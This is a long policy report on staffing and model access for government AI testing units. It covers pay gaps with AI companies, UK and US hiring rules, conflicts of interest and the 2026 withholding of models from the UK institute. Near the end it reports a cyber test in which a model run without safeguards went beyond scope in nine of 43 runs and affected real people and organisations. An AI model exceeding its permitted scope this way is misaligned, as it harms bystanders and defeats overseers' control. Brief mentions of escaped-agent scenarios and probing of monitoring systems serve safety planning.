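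Under HM Treasury's *Guidance for the approval of senior pay* (2025), the Chief Secretary to the Treasury, a minister, must approve a new appointment if total remuneration exceeds £174,000. Allowances count towards that figure, but the normal pension doesn't. The department must allow at least three weeks for a decision and apply again if its preferred candidate negotiates above the approved sum. It can ask for room to negotiate with an exceptional candidate, but it mustn't advertise this. For senior civil service posts, the Cabinet Office handles cases within set limits on the Treasury's behalf.

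In 2025 the Treasury raised the threshold above which new salaries need a senior minister's approval from £150,000 to £174,000 (Markson, 2025, *Treasury hikes threshold for when new salaries require senior minister's approval*). AISI's standard scale still ends at £145,000, just below the old threshold, so the approval rule alone doesn't explain why it hasn't risen.

The American ceiling is almost the same. In 2026, most US federal employees can't earn a salary above $197,200, which is Level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay table for senior political appointees. CAISI's staff are paid under NIST's own broad pay bands instead of the government's usual grades. The bands give managers more freedom over starting salaries and raises, but the same ceiling applies. A few senior scientific posts can pay more, up to about $228,000. The centre's $10 million budget is a tighter limit than these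 pay ceilings. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year including benefits, 40 of them would use the whole budget and leave nothing for running tests.

The EU's AI Office recruited its first technology specialists in 2024 mainly as contract agents in function group IV, the Commission's grade for graduate-level temporary staff, where basic pay starts at a little over €4,000 a month. The office set its lead scientific adviser post at the much more senior grade AD13, which pays roughly €13,500 to €15,000 a month. EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, and those who move from another country usually get a 16% expatriation allowance, so their take-home pay compares better than their gross pay does. Even so, a specialist on the starting grade earns less than one at AISI's Level 3.

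### What companies pay

AI companies usually offer a salary plus equity, which is shares or rights to shares received over several years. Salaries are easier to find out than equity, partly because California and some other US states make employers publish pay ranges in job adverts. Zero G Talent's *Research Scientist Compensation Across Frontier Tech*, which combines advertised ranges with reports from users, gives a median base salary of $295,000 at OpenAI and $300,000 at Anthropic, though the Anthropic figure is based on only two reports. Another page on the same site, *Research Scientist at Anthropic* (2026), gives a median of $323,000 from seven entries, nearly all in San Francisco. The samples are small, but all three medians are around $300,000.

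Equity is much larger and harder to estimate. In February, Fortune (2026) put OpenAI's stock-based pay at an average of $1.5 million per employee, about six times what Google was paying when it went public, after adjusting for inflation. It also reported that late-stage startups give research scientists equity grants of $2 million to $4 million. Employees typically receive these grants over four years, so each is worth $500,000 to $1 million a year if the share price doesn't change.

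The OpenAI average covers about 4,000 employees in all kinds of jobs, and a few very large grants could pull it well above what most of them get. But Zero G Talent's median for *total* pay at OpenAI, $370,000, is almost certainly too low, since it would mean only $75,000 a year beyond salary.

Fortune (2026) reported in March that companies were competing most fiercely for fewer than 1,000 scientists able to build the most advanced language models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that Meta, a competitor, was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though almost nobody gets such an offer. A government unit cannot outbid companies for these scientists, but it doesn't need many of them to run good tests.

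### One offer, worked through

An AISI researcher at Level 7 earns £145,000, made up of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 allowance. The pension contribution is 28.97% of the base only, or £21,613, which brings the total package to £166,613. The contribution is about 15% of actual pay, roughly half the advertised rate.

The pension contribution depends on how pay is split between base salary and allowance. If AISI paid the same £145,000 as an £80,000 base and a £65,000 allowance, for example, the contribution would rise to £23,176. If the full £145,000 were base salary, it would be about £42,000. Paying so much of the total as an allowance therefore saves the government around £20,000 a year for each researcher at this level, but reduces the researcher's pension.

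At $1.33 to the pound, the AISI salary of £145,000 is about $193,000, or about $222,000 with pension. OpenAI's median salary of $295,000 is 1.5 times that salary, and nearly 2.5 times the £90,000 paid to a researcher in the middle of Level 4.

Equity makes the gap much larger. A $295,000 salary with a late-stage startup's grant comes to between $795,000 and $1.3 million a year, or roughly four to six times the Level 7 package. With OpenAI's average equity, it is about eight times. These figures use American pay, and the gap is probably smaller for someone determined to stay in London, because AI companies generally pay less there than in San Francisco.

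### What the ratios leave out

Equity can fall in value, and shares in a private company may be difficult to sell, but equity makes leaving expensive. An engineer who resigns halfway through a four-year grant of $4 million gives up $2 million, on top of any drop in salary. A government can't offer anything similar because it has no shares to give. It may also have to ask a recruit to sell shares already received, because an official who tests a company's models shouldn't profit when that company does well.

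Access to computing power affects what a researcher can achieve and so what they can earn later. Some questions about how models learn only come up in very large training runs, which very few organisations can pay for. AISI offers "ample compute", which is enough for testing models and many experiments, but a specialist in training the largest models would have to give up that work to join.

Skills also go out of date quickly. For its May research posts, AISI wanted people who could build and supervise AI agents, which would have been a strange requirement in 2023, when agents were far less reliable. An engineer who leaves a company for two years may return after colleagues have changed how they train models, and may have to accept a more junior job. AISI's five days of learning a year can't make up for that. The best protection is to keep doing research on current models, so a unit that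 turns its specialists into full-time policy advisers adds to their financial sacrifice.

AISI researchers have access that companies can't easily match. They can test unreleased models from several developers and, for some work, compare the models' written reasoning across companies. An OpenAI employee rarely sees inside an unreleased Anthropic model, or the reverse. This access may be worth a good deal of money to someone who wants to know how the whole field is moving.

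### Why one team's pay is hard to raise

The Government Digital Service's lead data engineer has the same £74,605 base salary as an AISI researcher at Level 6 or 7. The engineer's allowance is at most £11,657, while the Level 7 researcher's is £70,395. AISI can defend the difference by pointing to what each could earn elsewhere, but the engineer is also skilled and has offers from companies. Any further raise for AISI gives other technical teams a reason to ask for one too. The Treasury's senior pay guidance requires departments to show that a proposed salary is consistent across grades and that they have considered its effect on the rest of the public sector.

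There are similar problems within AISI. In June 2026 it sought two people to run the institute as "equal co-leaders". It offered £230,000 to £240,000 for the scientific role (AI Security Institute, *Chief Research Officer*) and £100,000 to £162,500 for the role covering policy, national security and operations (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*). Even at the top of that range, the director would earn £67,500 less than the chief research officer's minimum. The chief research officer's pension contribution of £66,631 is 28.97% of the full £230,000, without the split that reduces researchers' pensions.

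Managers can end up earning less than their staff. The AI Security Institute's *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)* post, which involves a unit of around 120 people, paid £81,000 to £117,800. A Level 7 researcher gets at least £27,000 more. This is unusual in a civil service where pay normally follows seniority, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, since many technology companies pay their best engineers more than some managers.

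High public salaries attract attention that company salaries don't. Civil Service World put the salary in the headline of *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*, even though it was within the usual senior range. The chief research officer's pay is well above the Prime Minister's, and a minister who approves it has to defend it to voters who earn far less, often before the recruit has produced any results.

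The cost of closing the gap depends heavily on whether the government matches only salaries or equity as well. Suppose AISI had 100 technical staff on an average of £105,000 and raised them all to OpenAI's median salary, about £222,000. That would add roughly £12 million a year before payroll tax and pensions, a little under a fifth of the institute's £66 million budget, which would be expensive but possible. Matching OpenAI's average equity as well would add another £113 million a year, far more than the institute's budget.

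A department also faces limits on spending the £12 million. Under the Cabinet Office's *Civil service pay remit guidance 2026 to 2027*, it needs approval from Treasury ministers if changes to pay raise its costs by more than 3.5%. The limit covers the department's whole pay bill, so a large raise for one team can leave less for everybody else. According to the UK Government's *Digital, data and AI specialists*, the government opened a higher pay framework for digital specialists to all departments in March 2025, but they had to fund it by spending less on outside providers. AISI's research posts are outside that framework and need a separate justification.

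### How much pay decides

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. The institute's staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It has also kept hiring at the same pay since 2024, which would be difficult if candidates cared only about salary.

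But this evidence comes from people who took the jobs, so it can't show how many others saw the salary and never applied. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link their claim to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), an article by the Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment. The article describes how AISI hired people but doesn't compare them with the ones it lost.

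The regulator's article is more useful on another obstacle, slow hiring. It reports that the most sought-after AI candidates expect to start work about a week after applying, which ordinary civil service hiring can't match without special exemptions. AISI's listings describe as many as six hiring stages, plus security checks. A candidate whose company offer expires within days may turn AISI down even if the pay is acceptable.

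Departures are weaker evidence about pay than they might seem. AISI's careers page includes praise from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it lists as its former chief scientist and former research director, but it doesn't give their reasons for leaving. Jade Leung stepped back for personal reasons. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) covers a move from public office at a British research funding agency towards a company, but the controversy was over a conflict of interest, not salary.

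The government's own salary offers are better evidence that pay matters for the most senior posts. In 2025 the AI Security Institute's *Research Director* advert gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the normal range for senior technical staff and said the institute would consider more for that post. A year later the institute was offering its chief research officer at least £230,000. Officials are unlikely to have sought approval for that salary and risked press criticism if they had expected to fill the job at £145,000.

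How much pay affects a candidate's decision probably depends on what they would otherwise be doing. A British university typically pays a researcher who has recently finished a doctorate between £40,000 and £50,000. AISI's Level 4 salary is close to double that, so the institute offers such a researcher a raise as well as better access to models. Someone who has spent three years training frontier models at a company, and still has unvested shares, may be giving up more than a million dollars a year. AISI can build a strong testing team mostly from recent doctoral graduates, but it will struggle to keep many experienced company researchers, who are the most likely to know what the next models will be able to do.

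A unit could check this fairly easily by asking everyone who turns down an offer or resigns what they will earn instead, how long the hiring process took and what would have changed their mind, and recording the answers by level. If Level 4 candidates mostly drop out because another employer responded first, a higher allowance would waste money. If people at Level 7 mostly leave for equity, an extra £20,000 won't keep them either, and the unit would do better to plan for short stays.

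## Hiring and keeping specialists on public pay

A government that can't match company salaries can still hire faster, borrow staff temporarily or pay outsiders to do some of the work. AISI has relied heavily on two-year appointments that skip the usual open competition. These helped it grow quickly, but many of its specialists have a fixed end date from the day they join.

### The taskforce of 2023

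When Ian Hogarth arrived at DSIT in June 2023 to chair what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, the department had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. He had three years' experience in the field and had paused his PhD in April to join. In its first progress report in September 2023, after 11 weeks, the Taskforce said its team had "over 50 years of collective experience at the frontier of AI", which it called an order-of-magnitude increase in the state's capacity.

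Going from three years to 50 is closer to a seventeenfold increase, but adding up years is a poor way to measure expertise. The taskforce gave no headcount, and ten people with five years each would produce the same total as two veterans and a group of students. A year of training large models at a company counts the same as a year of theory at a university. The total also rises every year that nobody leaves, even if the staff never work with a new model. Counting how many people had built or tested a model released in the past 18 months would have been more useful.

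The taskforce grew quickly partly because it didn't insist on hiring everyone. Yarin Gal became research director but kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge professor, helped plan the research before that November's international summit. Two people came on secondment from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit they had founded. Outside groups did some of the testing, and the prime minister's data science team helped provide computing power. A new unit elsewhere could copy these arrangements, but it might not have a prime minister who cared about the subject or a summit to serve as a deadline.

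The research team kept growing after the taskforce became a permanent institute. According to the AI Security Institute's progress reports, the team tripled in capacity by the end of October 2023, took on 23 more researchers by February 2024 and passed 30 technical staff that May. The institute then announced an office in San Francisco, partly to reach candidates who wouldn't move to London.

### Two-year posts and block approvals

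British law normally requires the civil service to choose the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission can allow exceptions, and departments approve most of these themselves. Departments can approve exceptions of up to two years for jobs below Pay Band 2, which is roughly director level, according to a letter from the Commission to heads of department (Civil Service Commission, 2024). For jobs at or above that band, they need the Commission's agreement first.

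This was a problem for AISI because a specialist's salary can put their job in Pay Band 2 even if they manage nobody. DSIT raised it with the Commission in 2024, and together they piloted "class approvals", which give a department permission to fill a type of job before it has found the people, without applying again for each hire. A "bulk approval" does the same for a group of people the department has already named.

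In return, AISI had to keep to the agreed types of role, interview candidates on both technical skill and behaviour, and report regularly on whom it had appointed. The Civil Service Commission started with a small number of posts, expanded the pilot once it was satisfied with the reporting, and later offered the same arrangement to other organisations. The Commission didn't say how long AISI's hires now take, so it is hard to tell how close AISI is to the one week that candidates expect.

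The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) names 15 AISI appointees for April to September 2025, including the heads of testing and alignment as well as several software and research engineers. The real number is probably higher, since the list leaves out lower-paid staff and anyone whose name the Commission withheld. All 15 had 24-month terms. Most of those terms will end in 2027, when AISI will have to get an extension, hold an open competition or let the person go.

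A two-year term is short for this work. If a recruit needs four months to learn how government operates and starts looking for another job six months before the term ends, only 14 months of full attention remain. That is perhaps enough time to test a few generations of models, but not to see whether a forecast came true.

Exceptions to open competition cost almost nothing, but they reduce public trust. They made up 4,498 of the civil service's 60,544 appointments in 2024–25, or about one in 13, according to the Civil Service Commission's annual report. The Commission's 2024 letter mentioned public interest in several recent cases. Asked about its own exceptions since the July 2024 election, DSIT said in its *Response* that many were technical staff for AISI, with skills the civil service didn't have.

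The civil servants' union FDA objected to bulk hiring when the Commission relaxed the rules to staff the preparations for Brexit. According to FDA's *Suspending open and fair competition for Brexit is a worrying development*, departments could then keep such recruits for three years instead of two and pay them up to £142,500 instead of £87,000. If a minister used a class approval to give a job to a political ally, AISI and everyone else would probably lose this hiring route. Publishing the names is a sensible protection against that.

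A class approval covers only how a department chooses people. To pay them outside the normal framework, as AISI does with its technical allowance, the department must make a separate case to the Treasury. The arrangement could fail slowly if a later minister froze the allowance, even without cutting any posts.

### Secondments

On a secondment, an employer lends someone to government for a fixed period while continuing to employ them. The employer may go on paying some or all of the salary, so government can get someone it could not otherwise afford. The British rules treat a secondment as an exception even when the department held an open competition for it.

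Other parts of the British government often use secondments. The Commission's 2025 list includes 12 lawyers on loan to the Competition and Markets Authority for five to eight months, and four academics who joined the Foreign Office for two years. None of AISI's 15 appointees on that list was a secondee. AISI does take secondees, but it has good reason to prefer employing its senior testers directly. Someone on loan from an AI company would still be paid by that company, own its shares and have a manager there while examining its models or a competitor's. A university lecturer on loan presents fewer problems, though the university can usually recall the lecturer for the autumn term.

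### The American hiring authorities

In the United States, the same choices depend on legal powers called hiring authorities. In its November 2025 study *Building AI Surge Capacity*, the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, examined how the government could use these powers to bring in outside experts during an emergency. These rules also affect ordinary short-term hiring. The institute found three authorities especially relevant.

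| Authority | Who is eligible | Time to hire | Pay | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | Usually 3–6 months, up to a year | Agency and lender agree a split; the lender can pay it all | Excludes for-profit companies; two years, renewable once |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | Potentially fast, but internal reviews can cause delays | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nothing if the expert waives it | Can't do the work of the agency's regular staff |
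| Schedule A appointment | Almost anyone under most versions; one is only for university faculty | Usually weeks or months | Agency pays on the normal federal scale | The version for a "critical hiring need" allows at most 60 days a year |

Each hiring authority rules out something that a testing centre needs. Assignments under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act are cheap and flexible, but they exclude employees of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who know the newest models best. Those employees can join through expert appointments, but they can't then do work that the agency's own staff already do. This is awkward for the American testing centre, whose regular staff test AI models. Schedule A avoids both problems, but appointments under its broadest version end after two months.

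An agency can also designate someone as a special government employee, which is a legal status rather than a way of hiring. It lets a person work for the government for up to 130 days a year under lighter conflict-of-interest rules. They can keep their outside salary during that time, which makes a short spell in government much easier to accept.

Congress can create a new hiring authority at any time, often in only a sentence or two. One lets the State Department appoint up to 25 people to cyber positions. Many of these laws waive the normal rules on both competitive hiring and pay, which in Britain would need separate approvals from two bodies. They may also expire, so the agency has to plan for the possibility that Congress won't renew them.

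Hiring quickly doesn't guarantee that people stay. The Department of Homeland Security recruited roughly 50 people for its AI Corps in a 2024 hiring drive, but several later resigned or took the Trump administration's offer to leave.

### Contracts with outside evaluators

Some of the best testers would rather not become officials, so the 2023 taskforce partnered with outside organisations. ARC Evals, a nonprofit, had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security company, worked on the overlap between AI and cybersecurity. The taskforce announced these partnerships within its first 11 weeks, sooner than it could have built either team itself.

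Under US federal procurement rules, choosing a supplier for a formal contract sometimes takes two years, by which time the product may be out of date. The Institute for Law & AI suggests agreeing terms with several suppliers in advance and ordering work when it is needed. Setting up such a contract takes several months or more, but each order under it takes between a few weeks and two months. An agency can also skip full competition when the need is urgent enough.

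The main weakness of contracting is that a government needs its own experts to judge a contractor's work. US rules require an agency to keep enough skilled staff to do this and to come up with alternatives. Without them, officials will tend to accept whatever the contractor recommends. Evaluators also have other clients, and a firm that tests a model for the government this year may want the model's developer as a customer next year. Contracts are therefore better suited to specialised questions, such as whether a model can help with one kind of cyberattack, than to the overall judgement of whether a model is dangerous.

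### A reserve for emergencies

The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes permanent staff from surge capacity, experts the government can call up for days or weeks. It argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on competitive salaries would cost too much and break the federal pay ceilings. Their knowledge would also go out of date, because the people who understand the newest models are mostly those who work on them every day. Nobody can be sure which skills an emergency will require. The institute's study outlines seven possible crises that could occur within two to five years, including a hidden fault that lets an attacker trigger an AI system in critical infrastructure, and an AI agent that escapes its limits and spreads across networks.

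Existing procedures are too slow for any of these. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, and the highest security clearances take at least six months and often a year or more.

The institute's most ambitious recommendation is a National AI Reserve Corps. A program office would recruit experts from companies, universities and nonprofits and get them cleared in advance. They would be on a "zero-hour" footing, staying in their normal jobs until the government called. They would train together, perhaps twice a year, because former officials warned that civilian reserves often fail when it is unclear who is in charge. They would serve as special government employees, with job protection similar to that of military reservists.

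The institute leaves open which agency should host the corps. The White House has prestige but few operational staff, and NIST has the right expertise but a small, busy testing centre. The Department of Energy has laboratories full of scientists, though emergencies aren't its main job. Homeland Security handles emergencies, but several researchers at frontier companies told the institute they would be less willing to work there.

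The institute's other five recommendations are more modest. Agencies would list the AI security experts they already have and add contract clauses letting them redirect contractors in a crisis. Congress would create a hiring authority for AI security specialists or open the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to companies. Agencies would also speed up clearances and employ recruiters who understand the field. Some of this could happen within months without new laws, but the institute thinks only the reserve might be enough by itself.

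The study relies on legal analysis and interviews, and nobody has yet tested a reserve of this kind. The reserve's weakest point is probably that it depends on employers to release staff in a crisis. If attackers used an OpenAI model to shut down several hospitals, OpenAI would want to keep its best security staff, and so would every rival with a similar model. The institute recognises this risk, and notes that a university or nonprofit can legally end an Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment at any time. Its suggestions for employers include tax incentives and public recognition, but these might do little to persuade them during such an attack.

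A reserve also can't replace a foresight unit, because permanent staff have to notice that an emergency is starting, work out what kind it is and know whom to call. The institute excludes prevention from its study and calls for separate research on how to hire more people for prevention work.

### AISI's staff and leaders in late 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives its size only in round numbers. Its *About* page listed more than 100 technical staff in mid-2026, about three times as many as in May 2024, in addition to policy and operations staff. Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years. By October hiring seemed to have slowed. AISI's job board had eight listings, and at least four of them, including one for research director, only invited expressions of interest. A pause might be due to the planned move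 out of DSIT, or AISI might have been fully staffed.

Neither the About page nor the careers page gives a turnover rate, so the clearest evidence on departures concerns the institute's leaders. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, was promoted within DSIT in 2025. Adam Beaumont of the intelligence agency GCHQ replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Beaumont returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a technology founder who had helped set up the institute, became director (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Jade Leung gave up her full-time post in September. By late 2026 the institute also described Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist.

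The institute has had three directors in about a year, and in the second half of 2026 it lost its interim director, chief technology officer and chief scientist. That is a lot of turnover for a body whose access to unreleased models depends on personal trust. But most of the leavers whose next jobs are publicly known didn't go to AI companies. Ilott and Beaumont stayed in government, Leung took part-time roles, and Brigit Goebelbecker, a strategy principal, left to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit.

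There is some continuity too. Nate Burnikell, who became chief strategy officer in August, was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later ran AISI's research unit, according to his government biography, *Nate Burnikell*. Career civil servants like Burnikell may be easier to keep than researchers. A unit needs some staff who remember why it made a forecast three years earlier, and not all of them need to be able to train a model.

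### Brussels and the smaller institutes

Contract agents at the EU's AI Office can stay at the Commission for up to six years in total, three times as long as an AISI specialist on a standard exception. But candidates normally have to be EU citizens and pass the EU's general reasoning tests as well as an interview. AISI can sponsor a visa for an American or Indian engineer whom the AI Office would usually have to reject.

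The EU makes up for some of this with a scientific panel of up to 60 outside experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. The AI Act requires them to be independent of AI providers, which prevents the most obvious conflicts of interest but also excludes anyone currently building a frontier model. Because the members have other jobs, they can warn the AI Office about a risk but can't do its daily testing.

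The American centre had just over 20 staff when the Institute for Law & AI studied it in 2025, including specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and biosecurity. In a team of that size, one resignation can end an area of work, because there may be only one person who knows how to run the biology tests. A vacancy in the centre's leadership makes it harder to replace a specialist who leaves.

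Canada's institute does much of its work through other organisations. CIFAR, which funds academic research, supports projects that university scientists propose, while the National Research Council handles projects that the government chooses. This is probably the most practical model for a country with good universities and no leading AI company. It avoids most of the hiring problem, but professors on grants don't brief a minister at short notice. The government still needs a few full-time specialists who can interpret the results.

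### Obstacles other than pay

Security clearance causes the most trouble. The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but its *Careers* page explains that the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level at least ten. An engineer who moves from Toronto for a 24-month appointment would qualify for the lower levels at about the time the job ended. AISI could still employ that engineer in a post that needs no vetting, but not on the classified parts of a question.

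The United States is stricter, since only citizens can get a clearance. In 2022, non-citizens earned 59% of the AI doctorates awarded by American universities. Past drug use can also disqualify an applicant, and agencies disagree about how far back to look. Some agencies take weeks or months to accept a clearance granted by another agency.

Peter Wallich, a former senior adviser on AI risk at AISI, described other obstacles in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. One is name-blind recruitment, in which assessors don't see who the applicant is. This reduces bias but can hide niche talent, because the best evidence about an AI researcher is often a paper or software, and it's hard to show either without revealing who made it. Standard interview panels, which ask everyone the same general questions, may also fail to recognise an unusually good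 answer about model training. AISI relies on coding tests and technical interviews, and doesn't require answers in the civil service's usual rigid format.

Wallich also criticised rigid promotion structures. In most of the civil service, people get a significant raise by moving up a grade, and higher grades usually involve managing others. An excellent tester then has to choose between better pay and the work they are good at. AISI's technical levels partly solve this, since a researcher there can earn more than some managers. But a researcher who moves to a department without such levels faces the same choice again.

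Slow purchasing can waste the time of people who were hard to recruit. If a specialist on a two-year contract waits six months for computing power, the government loses a quarter of the appointment. AISI avoided this at first by borrowing capacity from the prime minister's data team, and it now has priority access to national supercomputers. A new unit should probably arrange its computing before its first researcher arrives, even if that means renting it at a high price.

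Government recruiters can also struggle to judge candidates in a field they don't know, especially when some of the strongest have no advanced degree. Training helps with this. Wallich and a colleague developed a course on frontier AI that has reached more than 400 civil servants. It may help them choose model testers, though it won't qualify them to test models themselves.

### Conflicts of interest

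A former employee of an AI company may still own shares in it. US ethics officials treat those shares as a possible conflict of interest from the day the employee receives them, even if the employee can't sell them for years. Federal criminal law forbids officials, including special government employees, from taking a substantial part in a matter that would directly affect their own finances. The ban also covers matters that would affect the finances of a current outside employer, or of one with which the official is discussing a job. Most of these rules for individuals don't apply to contractors, which makes contracts a convenient way to bring in specialists but leaves a gap in the protection against conflicts of interest.

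Jobs that people hope to get can influence them as much as shares they own. A tester who wants to work at Anthropic has a reason to avoid embarrassing it, and may not notice that this affects their work. A tester who has already accepted a job there may know what a competitor's unreleased model can do. Secondees have both problems, because they know when they will return to their employer.

In September 2026, Parliament took up the prominent case of Matt Clifford, chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious scientific research with public money. He had been vice-chair of the 2023 taskforce's advisory board and an AI adviser to the prime minister. Anthropic had since given him a senior role, and he intended to keep the ARIA chair.

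Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September to AI minister Kanishka Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She described the Anthropic job as a global lobbying role. She asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to the arrangement, what would stop commercially valuable information from leaving ARIA, and whether some conflicts are too serious for recusal (staying out of the decisions concerned). Clifford has since resigned as chair of ARIA.

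A junior researcher from OpenAI can be recused from work on OpenAI's models and still be useful to a foresight unit. Recusal is harder for the chair of an agency where much of the research involves AI, because too many decisions would be off limits. The problem would be worse for the head of a testing unit, who has to sign off findings about every major developer. The safer rule for leaders is to allow no current company role.

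Banning all movement between government and AI companies would be a mistake. A unit without people from the companies would learn about new training methods late and might miss what a developer had left out of a briefing. Leung once led OpenAI's governance team, and Irving has also worked in AI companies. AISI would have been much weaker without them. People who return to industry can also be useful, since they know what government testers need and may persuade their new employer to provide it. Because appointments last two years, a government that objected to anyone leaving for a company would soon have few applicants.

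Several safeguards would allow most movement of staff between AI developers and the unit. Recruits could declare their shares and sell those in any company the unit tests, or stay off that company's models if they can't sell. For their first year, they could be allowed to explain a former employer's methods to colleagues but not to write the findings about its models. All staff could be required to report job discussions with a developer as soon as they became serious, and lose access to its competitors' secrets that day.

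Small teams will struggle to follow these rules. If three of the four people who understand a new OpenAI model used to work at OpenAI, excluding them leaves one person to test it and nobody to check the result. The unit could let the former employees do the technical work, as long as someone with no connection to the company reviewed it and the final report disclosed their past employment.

Waiting periods for staff who leave are the hardest safeguard to set. British rules can restrict what senior officials do for up to two years after they leave, but a researcher whose skills go out of date quickly may refuse a job that comes with a long waiting period. A shorter, paid waiting period would be fairer. Six months at AISI's top standard salary would cost £72,500 a person, and by then much of what they knew about the unreleased models of their new employer's rivals would probably be public.

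## Getting access to models and company information

Even a team of former OpenAI and Anthropic engineers can't test a model without access to it. AISI and CAISI see unreleased models only with the developer's permission, while the EU has been able to enforce a legal right to information and access since August 2026. The British arrangement partly broke down in September 2026, when the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US officials had tested them.

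### What a unit needs to see

| Material | What a unit can learn from it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Released models | What customers, including criminals, can do today | Safeguards can hide what the model could do without them |
| Unreleased models | What customers will be able to do in a few weeks | Testing time is short, and the final version may differ |
| Models kept for internal use | What the company can do that nobody else can | Outsiders may not know the model exists |
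| Developers' safety test results | What the developer has already found | The developer chose the tests and how hard to try |
| Incident reports | How models misbehave in real use | Someone has to notice the incident and report it |
| Research plans | What may arrive in a year or two | Plans change, and companies guard them closely |

Models kept for internal use are the easiest to overlook. A company can use a new model to write software and run experiments for months before selling it. Suppose that in January a developer finishes a model that can find serious flaws in banking software, and releases it in June. A government team that starts testing in June might discover this ability within a day, but its warning would be five months late, however skilled its researchers were.

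Depth of access matters too. In a 2026 test, AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model ran without the cyber safeguards the company puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organisations. With the safeguards on, a tester would have learned less, because a blocked request doesn't show whether the model could have carried it out.

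That test also shows why a developer might hesitate. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as it then did in all its cyber testing. A government body that wants powerful models with their safeguards off has to be able to contain them, and a developer can reasonably ask for proof that it can. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and in October it published an account of its other security changes.

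A unit also needs a generous usage allowance. AISI found that AI agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power, so a government team may mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one if the developer gives it only a small allowance.

### What companies have shared voluntarily

AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. Late that year, AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In November 2025 AISI reported on an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. It signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind the following month and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. By July 2026 its staff were also looking for weaknesses in the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally, which outsiders rarely see.

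In return, AISI's specialists look for flaws at no charge, and developers can say that independent experts examined their models. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described the work as helping developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". But the arrangement is weakest when a government most needs it, because a developer that expects a finding to delay a major launch can avoid the finding by not sharing the model.

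The American centre relies on companies to grant access voluntarily too. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with it in August 2024 that covered major new models before and after release.

However, American officials have much more influence over these companies than British officials do. CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (July 2026) that the administration had started to decide which companies and organisations could use new frontier models, and had asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official told CNBC that the White House doesn't approve private companies' releases. But a developer whose foreign sales depend on Washington will find it hard to refuse a request from American testers, and Britain has nothing comparable to threaten or offer.

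### The models held back in September 2026

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without giving it to AISI first. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute. Anthropic said the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute didn't have the model.

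The British government played down the problem. According to AJ Bell, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its release the previous week. But ministers couldn't use Astra's results to learn what Mythos 5.1 could do.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted Opus 5.5 as the second model in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit. It is less clear whether OpenAI submitted Sol and Luna, because the reports describe only the request and OpenAI declined to comment.

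*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross leads that office and had reportedly also been co-managing CAISSI, so one official had a say in both the American tests and Britain's access. A senior administration official gave Politico two reasons for the request: the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official added that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

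The evidence for the request is fairly good. Politico relied on the senior official and another person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

The security argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws could find some in American government systems, and officials may want time to fix them before more people can use the model. But British hospitals and American agencies often run the same software, so joint testing would protect both.

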